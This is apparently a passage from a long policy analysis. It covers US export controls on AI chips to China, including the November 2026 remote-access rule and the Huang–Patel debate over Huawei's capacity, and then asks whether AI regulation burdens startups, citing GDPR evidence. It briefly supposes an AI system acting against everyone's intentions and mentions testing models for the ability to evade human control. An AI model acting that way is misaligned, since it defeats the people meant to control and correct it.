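On November 16 the administration released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Under the official text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on November 19, although the Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately. The 90-day grace period mentioned in some reports applies only to data centers that were already supplying large amounts of compute to companies from China or other restricted countries. Those data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

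Under the new rule, a seller needs a license to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of compute to such companies. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving such companies later. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Training a model with 10^26 operations on that many chips would take about ten years, so the exemption for small customers doesn't help anyone training a frontier model.

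The threshold covers a single data center or several that work together as one, so a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. Chips spread out this way would be reasonable for running a finished model, though poor for training a large one.

The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The exemption could be hard to police because ByteDance runs social media and also builds language models, and the same chips can do both. Data centers will have to check what their customers are doing.

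The second main change requires companies to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. The administration also threatened trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The license requirement partly revives the idea behind the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same document formally repeals, but it applies to far fewer countries.

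BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past remote access contestable, and data center operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to contest them.

### Congress

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned later that month. On December 3 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, whose hearing page, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, lists him as the only witness. Senators from both parties asked him about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). They also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

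The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia to preserve all relevant records. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China. The investigations haven't yet settled these accusations, but the hearing shows that tighter chip controls have support in both parties, including among Republicans who share Trump's aim of winning the race.

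Congress had not yet turned that support into law by mid-November. The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. ABC News also describes proposals in the Senate that would:

- let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China
- have the Commerce Department track chips to make sure nobody diverts them
- press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers

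The November rule already does much of what Lawler's bill would do, but an administration can withdraw a rule far more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The bill on licenses would probably change more. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips over about six months, and the public saw the details only because one committee chairman chose to release them.

Any bill that doesn't pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

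## Whether selling chips to China strengthens or weakens the American position

The Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China partly because officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that refusing to sell would hurt the United States. He defended that view in a long debate about export controls with Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jensen Huang* (April 2026).

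The case for selling makes four claims:

- China will have enough compute whether or not American companies sell it any.
- Refusing to sell speeds up Huawei, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead.
- If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's software, the world's AI will keep running on American technology.
- Sales to China pay for American research.

The claim about compute matters most. If it is true, selling does little harm, so even small benefits would justify it. Otherwise, the benefits have to outweigh the help that American chips give to Chinese AI.

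### Whether China already has enough compute

Chinese factories can't buy the machines that make the most advanced chips, so they mostly rely on an older process, called 7-nanometer, that fits fewer circuits onto a chip. Huang told Patel that this hardly matters, because 7-nanometer chips are roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which companies trained most of today's models, and China can connect more of them. The extra chips would use more electricity, but he said China has plenty of it, as well as empty, fully powered data centers.

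Huang is probably right that a Chinese lab can train a frontier model, since the restricted chips already in China probably provide far more compute than most Claude models of 2026 needed. But labs also need compute to run experiments and serve customers. Patel therefore argued that no particular amount is enough and that "any marginal compute is helpful".

Patel's main example was hacking. Anthropic's model Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic gave American companies early access so that they could fix their systems before a wider release. Patel said American labs reached this level first because they had more compute, and that a country with enough chips to run a million AI hackers is much more dangerous than one that can run a thousand. Huang answered that Americans and Chinese should agree on what not to use AI for. Such an agreement would be useful, but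 until there is one that both sides keep, even a month's head start has some value.

The point about electricity weakens Huang's case. Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but it doesn't produce more of them. If China really has powered but empty data centers, it lacks chips and could immediately use each one Nvidia sells it.

In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) asks why AI companies pay so much for Nvidia's chips if a larger number of old ones would do. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang told the Senate in December he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Buyers would have little reason to take that risk if Huawei could supply everything they needed.

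Chinese developers also say they are short of chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. In November 2026 the Chinese business outlet Caixin reported that Chinese labs were releasing new models more slowly because they lacked compute. DeepSeek's users began hitting limits on its chatbot on November 15, the day before the United States announced its rule on remote access, so the rule can't have caused them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and American labs' measures against distillation as threats to methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

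Complaints like these don't show how large the shortage is, since American labs also say they need more compute, and a chatbot can run short because it has gained users. Spending better indicates the difference in scale. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI this year, and puts China's buildout at 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

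### How much Huawei can make

McGuire's median estimate of Huawei's production follows the higher public estimates, and his generous estimate doubles the number of chips. He then multiplied the number of chips by their performance and compared the result with Nvidia's total.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
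| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, generous case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though it makes more chips each year, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. In late 2025 the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. McGuire expects that ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. Some of the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than its existing Ascend 910C.

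These are forecasts, and they cover only one company in each country. Chinese firms such as Cambricon also make AI chips, as do Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States. China's share of the world's compute is larger than Huawei's output suggests, because Chinese companies own and rent many American chips.

Huang gave Patel a much higher figure, saying Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips. He may have been counting differently. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and one research firm estimated that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it couldn't get enough high-speed memory. Even if Huawei did ship two million 910Cs, by McGuire's method it would have produced only about an eighth of Nvidia's computing power.

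The 2026 reports mostly describe market share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two Chinese companies to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the fall that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026) on the Russian site ServerNews. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of the Chinese market.

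Huawei could have a large market share and still make too few chips to meet demand if its competitors aren't allowed to sell theirs. The market-share reports don't show whether China is closing the gap, because they include neither the number of finished chips nor their performance.

Huawei may do better than McGuire expected. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the company is developing its own memory and connecting chips into large clusters, which could ease two of its main weaknesses. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 but will still trail Nvidia's best. McGuire calculates that it will be the first Huawei chip to beat the H200, which Nvidia began selling in 2024, so by that measure Huawei is more than three years behind.

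### Whether refusing to sell speeds up Huawei

In May 2025, Huang called export control "a failure" because it had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. He told Patel that the policy had brought Huawei customers, which gave it the scale it needed to improve.

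The controls probably sped up Chinese companies' efforts. A buyer who might lose access to Nvidia at any time has good reason to try a domestic chip, even a worse one. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes the controls, cites evidence that Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market for chip-making equipment rose from 25 percent to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. It was below 15 percent before the controls.

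Resuming sales wouldn't undo this, because China's government wants a domestic chip industry regardless. In 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls, its "Made in China 2025" plan called for far more domestic chips. McGuire thought in 2025 that China was turning away Nvidia's H20 to negotiate for something better. The United States then offered the H200, and China restricted that too. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, although Chinese technology companies wanted them.

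That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion to $18 billion, but Nvidia reported selling China only $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter. The stockpile may be smaller than AsiaOne's two sources said, or Nvidia may not yet have counted most of it as sold. Either way, China was limiting imports.

A government that approves imports case by case can also limit the harm to Huawei by admitting Nvidia chips only when Huawei can't fill an order. Those sales would give China extra compute without taking many customers from Huawei, which is the reverse of what Huang wants.

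More customers also wouldn't help Huawei much right now if it can already sell every chip it makes. It needs memory and better factories. Today's sales can eventually pay for those, so Huang's argument is stronger over ten years than over two.

The United States can hold Huawei back more directly by restricting the machines that make chips. Smith points out that hardly anyone in Washington argues against those restrictions, and thinks there is a debate over selling chips only because the restrictions have worked so well. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese companies couldn't make even the few chips they make now without foreign tools that the United States could control. Someone who wants to sell chips mainly to slow Huawei should therefore also want tighter rules on chip-making tools, which would slow Huawei without giving Chinese labs more compute.

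### Whether software keeps the world on American chips

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, lets programmers write code for its chips. Many AI developers learned on it, and moving a model to another company's chip can take a lot of work. Huang said half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States shouldn't give them up. China is also the largest contributor of open-weight models. He argued that if Chinese developers design these models for Huawei's chips, the models will run best on Chinese hardware when people in India, Africa and the Middle East download them. He said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

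Patel replied that Tesla and Apple sold excellent electric cars and phones in China, yet Chinese companies now dominate both markets there. Huang said "We are not a car", arguing that drivers can easily switch brands, while computing platforms such as Intel's and Arm's have kept their users for decades. He is right that software makes switching harder, but Patel also pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A big lab can pay engineers to adapt its software to other chips, so CUDA mostly locks in smaller companies that can't afford to.

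Chinese developers have already begun switching to domestic chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) describes GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as relying entirely on Chinese chips. An accelerationist who favors sales can cite this as a drawback of export controls. But it also shows that a determined Chinese company can leave Nvidia's CUDA software, so selling more chips may not keep these developers on American hardware for long.

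Huawei would also need chips to export, and it doesn't have enough even for China. The Straits Times reports that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. McGuire wrote that the 35,000 chips in one planned American sale to the United Arab Emirates had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. He also found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data center outside China. If foreign buyers can't get Huawei's chips, a model that runs best on those chips gives them little reason to choose Huawei.

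Huang thinks better design can make up for Chinese factories' older methods. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform 50 times as well as Hopper, although the transistors improved by only about 75 percent. Huawei could make some similar gains, and Chinese factories won't stay at 7 nanometers forever. Losing the world market is therefore a reasonable long-term worry, but Huawei's own schedule suggests it is not an immediate danger.

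CUDA's advantage also doesn't depend on selling China the H200, because programmers can learn CUDA on the weaker H20. But Chinese companies may not want the H20, since Huawei's 910C has several times its processing power. To keep customers, Nvidia has to offer something better than Huawei does. The chips that would best protect Nvidia's market share would therefore also help Chinese labs the most.

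### How much the revenue matters

Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25 was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua. The $2.4 billion of licensed chips it sold to China was about 2 percent of that. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia left such sales out of its forecast for the following quarter. Smith puts Nvidia's profit at up to $120 billion a year, so the company is not short of money for research.

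Huang can fairly answer that sales to China are small because of the controls. Before 2022, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Returning to that share, with sales elsewhere unchanged, would add roughly $113 billion to $151 billion a year. But Rhodium Group expects total AI investment in China to be $139 billion this year, and that also has to pay for buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, but China is unlikely to account for that much of Nvidia's revenue again soon.

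Sales to China also add less revenue than they seem to if Nvidia can sell everything it makes, because the factory capacity and memory used to make a chip for China could have been used to make one that an American customer would have bought. The revenue argument would be much stronger if AI spending elsewhere fell sharply and left Nvidia with unsold chips.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, as Forethought estimates, and American companies then sell China half a unit. If nobody in the United States would have bought those chips, China has 1.5 units and the ratio falls from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1. If the chips come out of American supply, the United States has 8.5 units left and the ratio falls to about 5.7 to 1.

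This assumes that Chinese factories keep making as many chips as before. If Huawei makes fewer chips because some buyers choose Nvidia instead, China gains less than half a unit. The table shows how the ratio changes with the amount of Chinese-made compute the sale displaces.

| Share of the sale that displaces Chinese-made compute | China's total | Ratio if the chips are extra | Ratio if they come out of American supply |
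|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| A quarter | 1.375 | 6.5 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |
| Half | 1.25 | 7.2 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| All | 1 | 9 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 |

The harm and the benefit of a sale both depend on how many Huawei chips it displaces. If Nvidia's chips fully replace Huawei's, China gains no compute and Huawei loses customers, so Huang is right on both counts. If they replace none, China gains the full half unit of compute and the sale does nothing to slow Huawei, though it might still keep some programmers on CUDA.

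The evidence suggests that selling American chips to China displaces few Huawei chips, at least for now. Chinese labs are short of chips, and Huawei struggles to make enough. Even a large sale couldn't displace more chips than Huawei makes. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, which is similar to an H200 but has slower memory, so the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would do the work of at least a million 910Cs. That is more than Huawei's output for 2026 in McGuire's median case, since half of the million chips he expected are a weaker model. Most of those H200s would therefore have to add to China's compute.

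McGuire also considers a sale of three million H200s in one year, which would be about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced. He estimates that it would give China more compute than its own factories could make until at least 2028 or 2029. Actual sales have been far smaller, but the example shows that a small part of Nvidia's production can be a very large addition for China, because China starts with so little.

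The United States would still be far ahead if its advantage fell from 9:1 to 6:1. The drop would matter more if American labs wanted to slow down, because they would need a larger share of their compute to keep up with Chinese labs and would have less left for safety work.

### Which fears fit which policy

People who fear that China will overtake the United States in frontier models have a strong reason to withhold chips, because labs need compute to build and run those models. People who think the contest is over who supplies the world's technology have a reason to sell, because American companies will lose Chinese customers if they don't. Both positions make sense, but people are inconsistent when they oppose safety rules because China might take the lead in frontier models, then defend Nvidia's chip sales as a way to keep market share.

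Scott Alexander roughly equates ten times as much compute with a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, if selling half a unit displaces nothing, it gives China 50 percent more compute and shortens the American lead by about two to four months. If half of the sale is displaced, the lead shrinks by one to two months. The true reductions may be half as large, since this conversion overestimates the current lead. But Alexander estimated that the main American safety laws would shorten the lead by only three to six days. Anyone who opposes those laws because of China should be much more worried about a sale of this size.

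Supporters of sales could respond that half a unit is far more than Nvidia has delivered, and that the United States keeps its best chips for itself. Small sales of old chips do little to weaken the American position. But people who want small safety rules can likewise argue that those rules do little harm, so someone who thinks that even a few days of delay would lose the race can't consistently defend chip sales this way.

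The charge of inconsistency doesn't fit Huang very well, since he rejects the idea that a single model will decide the contest. He describes AI as a five-layer cake, from energy and chips up to applications, and wants the United States to win in every layer. He asked Patel why one layer should lose a whole market to benefit another. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

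Huang told Patel that the United States should stay ahead, but he didn't say by how much, so the principle is too vague to settle how many chips to sell. The United States would have more compute than China at a ratio of 9 to 1, 6 to 1 or 2 to 1, but its labs would have much less room for error at 2 to 1.

Patel thought Huang contradicted himself by saying that Chinese companies would do just as well without Nvidia and yet would choose its chips if they could. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. The two claims are consistent, because Huawei's chips could be adequate but worse than Nvidia's. The larger that difference is, the easier it is for Nvidia to keep the Chinese market, but the more its chips help Chinese labs.

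Huang sometimes says that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program, rather than because they provide more compute. But chips that are easier to program save researchers time, so they would help Chinese labs too.

Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, took the opposite view of what winning means. According to Hendrix, he said at Huang's hearing that the race was "not simply about market share". His Democratic counterpart, Elizabeth Warren, wants to rein in AI development at home, but she also opposes chip sales that could help China's military. So people who favor racing ahead and people who favor slowing down can both want to restrict chips, because both want the United States, rather than China, to have the choice.

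Opponents of sales sometimes compare chips to weapons. Patel quoted Dario Amodei's remark that selling chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". It does exaggerate, because most chips run harmless software and China can make some of its own. But export controls have never applied only to weapons. The United States also restricts chip-making machines, which aren't weapons either.

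### How soon AI becomes far more capable

Selling a chip to China helps Chinese labs immediately, while any harm the sales do to Huawei builds up over years. Whether to sell therefore depends a lot on when the most important advances in AI will come.

Suppose China starts with 1 unit of compute and would grow it by 60 percent a year without American chips. If it buys American chips, it starts with 1.5 units, but Huawei has fewer customers and invests less, so China's compute grows by only 50 percent a year. The sale would give China more compute for a little over six years and less after that. Selling would therefore be a mistake if AI becomes powerful enough to decide a war within six years, but would help the United States if that takes 15.

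The growth rates are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the sale reduces China's growth only from 60 to 58 percent, then for about 32 years China is ahead of where it would have been without the sale. The smaller reduction seems more likely because Chinese officials protect Huawei.

Patel thinks the next few years are critical. Huang told him that, if so, it is even more important for the world's AI models to run on American technology during those years. That would be good for American chip companies, but it doesn't answer Patel's worry that a Chinese lab could build the best hacking model first. Such a model would endanger American companies just as much if it ran on Nvidia's chips, and Huang agreed that a Chinese lab building it first would not be good.

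In a January 2026 article that Brookings discusses, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued that chip policy should depend on whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, they wrote, the United States should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. Brookings accepted that reasoning but concluded in February that progress had stalled, so loosening the controls was the right direction.

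That judgment is now out of date. On Epoch AI's index, the best American models improved nearly as much between April and November 2026 as they usually do in a year. This removes the main reason for a policy that depends on AI having leveled off, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. Someone could still favor chip sales because they expect, as many economists do, that institutions will adopt even brilliant AI slowly.

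One option between selling everything and selling nothing is to hold back each Nvidia chip until Huawei can make a similar one in quantity. Sales would then be more likely to replace Chinese chips, and would add less to the computing power China could get elsewhere. On Huawei's published schedule, the H200 would qualify in about 2028. By then, however, Chinese developers may have moved to Huawei's software, and Nvidia would have to win them back.

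### The free-trade objection

The Internet Governance Project opposes the controls altogether. It argues that the AI race has no finish line that would give the winner lasting power, so keeping China a few months behind achieves very little. It thinks countries gain wealth and power by using technology across the economy, and that American companies lead because they compete for customers everywhere. It concludes that a country weakens itself when it restricts its best companies.

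The group cites Federal Reserve economists' estimates of the losses caused by export controls since 2010. The targeted Chinese companies lost $18 billion in market value, while the American companies that could no longer sell to them lost $158 billion. Those American companies' revenue also fell by an average of 8.9 percent, and they employed 7.3 percent fewer people.

These are serious costs, and supporters of controls should count them. But chip controls are meant to limit what China's labs and armed forces can do, and a fall in share prices doesn't measure that. The figures also cover many kinds of exports, while Nvidia's revenue doubled in the past year with very few sales to China. The argument about putting technology to use is also incomplete, because Chinese factories and hospitals need chips to run AI, and a shortage would slow adoption as well as frontier research.

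The objection is more convincing when other countries can supply the same goods. The group reports that China's imports of chip-making equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, but that the American share fell from 23 to 9 percent over ten years as Chinese companies bought more from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. In that market, controls the United States imposes alone may mostly shift sales to its allies. The objection is weaker for the best AI chips, because Nvidia's main competitors outside China are also American.

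The group also blames lobbying for Congress's enthusiasm for controls. It cites a report that the American memory maker Micron was a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to get allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment. Micron would benefit from the bill because it competes with Chinese memory makers. But Nvidia also has a commercial motive when it lobbies to sell chips, and neither company's lobbying changes the evidence on Huawei's output.

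Free traders also warn that the United States can use China's dependence on American chips against it only a limited number of times. The dependence gives the United States influence in a crisis because China could lose its supply, but each cutoff gives China more reason to find another supplier. This was a good argument for keeping trade open before 2022, but it is weaker now that Chinese officials have seen the United States ban the H20, allow it again and then offer the H200 with conditions. Even if Congress repealed every chip control, Chinese officials would have little reason to let their companies depend on Nvidia again.

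## Why regulation may weigh more on new firms than on large ones

Accelerationists' third argument is that regulation hurts startups more than large companies. This could be true even if a slowdown did little harm and China posed no threat.

### Why small companies pay more

When a new rule comes in, a company needs someone to read it, work out which products it covers, write the documents and answer the regulator's questions. Much of this work takes about as long for a product with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Economists call the expense a fixed cost because it doesn't grow with sales. The table shows what share of a company's revenue a fixed cost of $300,000 a year would take.

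| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 15% |
| $20 million | 1.5% |
| $500 million | 0.06% |
| $10 billion | 0.003% |

The table exaggerates the difference, because large companies have more products to check. But if the largest company had to spend $300,000 on each of 100 products, it would still pay only 0.3 percent of its revenue, a fiftieth of the smallest company's share.

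A compliance cost of $300,000 is realistic in Europe. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 estimate that a 50-person company would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the European Union's AI Act. If each employee costs €80,000 to €100,000 a year, that is 4 to 8 percent of the company's annual payroll.

Small companies may also pay more for the same work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that large firms can afford compliance teams, while small ones must hire consultants or slowly learn to do the work themselves. It argues that a tax on AI would burden small firms less, since every firm already knows how to file taxes. But a tax wouldn't reveal whether a model is dangerous, so it could replace only some kinds of regulation.

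Waiting for approval can cost a startup more than the paperwork does. A startup that has $3 million and spends $250,000 a month has a year to find customers or new investors. If it must wait four months for an approval, it spends $1 million while waiting, more than three times the compliance cost in the table. A large company can cover its expenses with revenue from its other products while it waits.

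Differences between state laws add to the work of compliance. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, criticizes overlapping chatbot rules on disclosure, safety, age checks and liability. A startup can often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so complying with ten similar laws rarely costs ten times as much as complying with one. This approach fails if a state bans the product, as Maine did with therapy chatbots.

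Liability is a particular problem for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as a company running the model on its own servers can. If the law made developers pay for whatever strangers did with their models, many would stop publishing the weights. Startups that build on free models would then have to buy access from a large company or use Chinese models.

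### What Andreessen Horowitz proposes

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) turned these complaints into a political program in July 2024. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to support politicians of any party who sided with startups.

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), the firm's head of AI policy, explains its main rule for AI: the government should punish people who use AI to commit fraud or violate civil rights, but not regulate how developers build models. He points out that lawmakers didn't regulate the basic protocols of the internet. He also writes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer without dictating how to make hammers.

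Governments do regulate how companies make airplanes and drugs, though, because a defect can kill people even when nobody misuses the product. An AI system that acts against everyone's intentions is more like a faulty airplane than a misused hammer, and there may be no criminal to punish.

The slogan "regulate use" is also misleading about which rules help startups. Most AI startups build applications on other companies' models, so laws on how businesses use AI affect them far more than laws on frontier development do. Colorado's original AI Act regulated use, and Andreessen Horowitz disliked it. In the firm's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault criticized the act's impact assessments and preferred a proposal that would just confirm that using AI to break the state's discrimination law is illegal. So by "regulate use," the firm mostly means punishing harm after it happens.

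This works reasonably well for discrimination by a company that can pay damages. Like liability, it works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway, and it deters a five-person startup least, because the startup owns so little. When the podcast's host asked whether future breakthroughs might require more than existing law, Perault conceded that existing law was a good place to start but that policy would probably go further.

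a16z's later plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, goes further and accepts a national transparency standard for models, with an exemption for less powerful ones. Developers would disclose basic facts such as who built the model, what it is for and which languages it supports. These facts would not show whether a model is dangerous, but the plan also suggests that a federal office test models for national security risks, including the ability to evade human control. Andreessen's 2023 essay had dismissed that danger, so the firm has moved somewhat closer to its opponents.

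### Whether large companies want regulation

Andreessen and Horowitz also repeat the charge from Andreessen's 2023 essay that large companies seek out regulation to keep startups from competing. They are describing regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves. The idea goes back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that industries can take control of their own regulation. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies it to AI, where a few rich companies already build most of the largest models and customers find it hard to switch providers.

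The accusation fits some of what happened in 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. He asked lawmakers to regulate smaller companies more lightly, but a startup that caught up with OpenAI would have needed a license to continue. In July, the White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with seven companies. a16z complains that the talks left out all other developers and every future startup. Two of the seven, Anthropic and Inflection, were less than three years old, though each had already raised more than $1 billion.

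Since then, most large AI companies have lobbied against binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although it didn't require a license. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by Microsoft's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz, said that rules should focus on the misuse of AI and that lawmakers should count the burden on startups as a cost. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Large companies would be unlikely to spend so much opposing rules that protected them.

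Anthropic is the main exception. It endorsed SB 53, and Dario Amodei now wants a federal law to pace frontier AI. In October 2025 David Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei's law would slow Anthropic too, but a company in first place has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. The suspicion is reasonable, but the danger Amodei describes may still be real.

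Andreessen Horowitz has its own interest in the rules. Karpf (2024) reported in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees, most of it to one that promotes cryptocurrency. Karpf argues that the firm opposes large companies only when they compete with its investments. The firm's agenda partly supports his argument, because it criticizes regulators for stopping large companies from buying startups. Investors profit from such sales, but the sales can also remove competitors from the market. The firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which are large companies.

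Perault answers that the firm's funds run for ten years, so the firm would lose money if AI products turned out to be scams. That gives it a reason to want customers to trust AI, but much less reason to care about harm to people who aren't customers.

A rule can favor large companies even if they opposed it. Large technology companies lobbied hard against Europe's privacy law, and most of the evidence on how regulation affects startups comes from that law.

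### Europe's privacy law and investment in startups

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to enforce it on May 25, 2018. Companies must get informed consent to collect personal data, let people correct or erase it, and protect it from theft. Fines can reach 4 percent of global revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared startup funding in Europe and the United States before and after GDPR enforcement began. Using data from July 2017 to September 2018, they found that the law reduced the number of weekly deals in Europe by 17.6 percent and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6 percent. Their method, difference-in-differences, assumes that funding in the two places would have changed in the same way without the law.

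The published version uses data from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals in the EU relative to the United States, and 30.3 percent fewer for companies up to three years old. Startups that sold to consumers lost more deals than those that sold to businesses, which makes sense for a law about personal data. The effect was strongest in the first six months and then partly faded.

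The method can make the damage look larger than it was. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and the law causes ten to move from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 and the United States 110, so the method gives an 18 percent drop, although Europe lost only 10 percent of its deals and the total number did not change. Europeans would still have reason to object to losing the companies, as would Americans if an AI law drove startups abroad.

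There is some evidence that American investors pulled back from European startups. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on personal data with those that don't, so a general boom in American investment couldn't explain the result. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. Investors may find it harder to judge a startup's legal risks from another continent.

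### Missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

Janßen and colleagues explain the missing apps with a simple model. A developer builds an app if its expected revenue exceeds the development cost. The law raises the cost and lowers the revenue by limiting targeted ads, so some projects no longer look worthwhile. Nobody knows in advance which apps will be hits, so a rule that discourages unpromising projects also prevents some hits. If developers could predict success perfectly, the public would lose only the weakest apps. The researchers found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the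 total number of new apps.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) attribute much of the drop to Google, which had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on one day in March 2018, almost two months before enforcement began. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of them in the quarters after the law took effect, close to its earlier rate of decline.

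This objection is strong, and the law probably did not remove a third of all apps, but it did have some effect. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. One developer had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. The survey did not include developers who had left the business.

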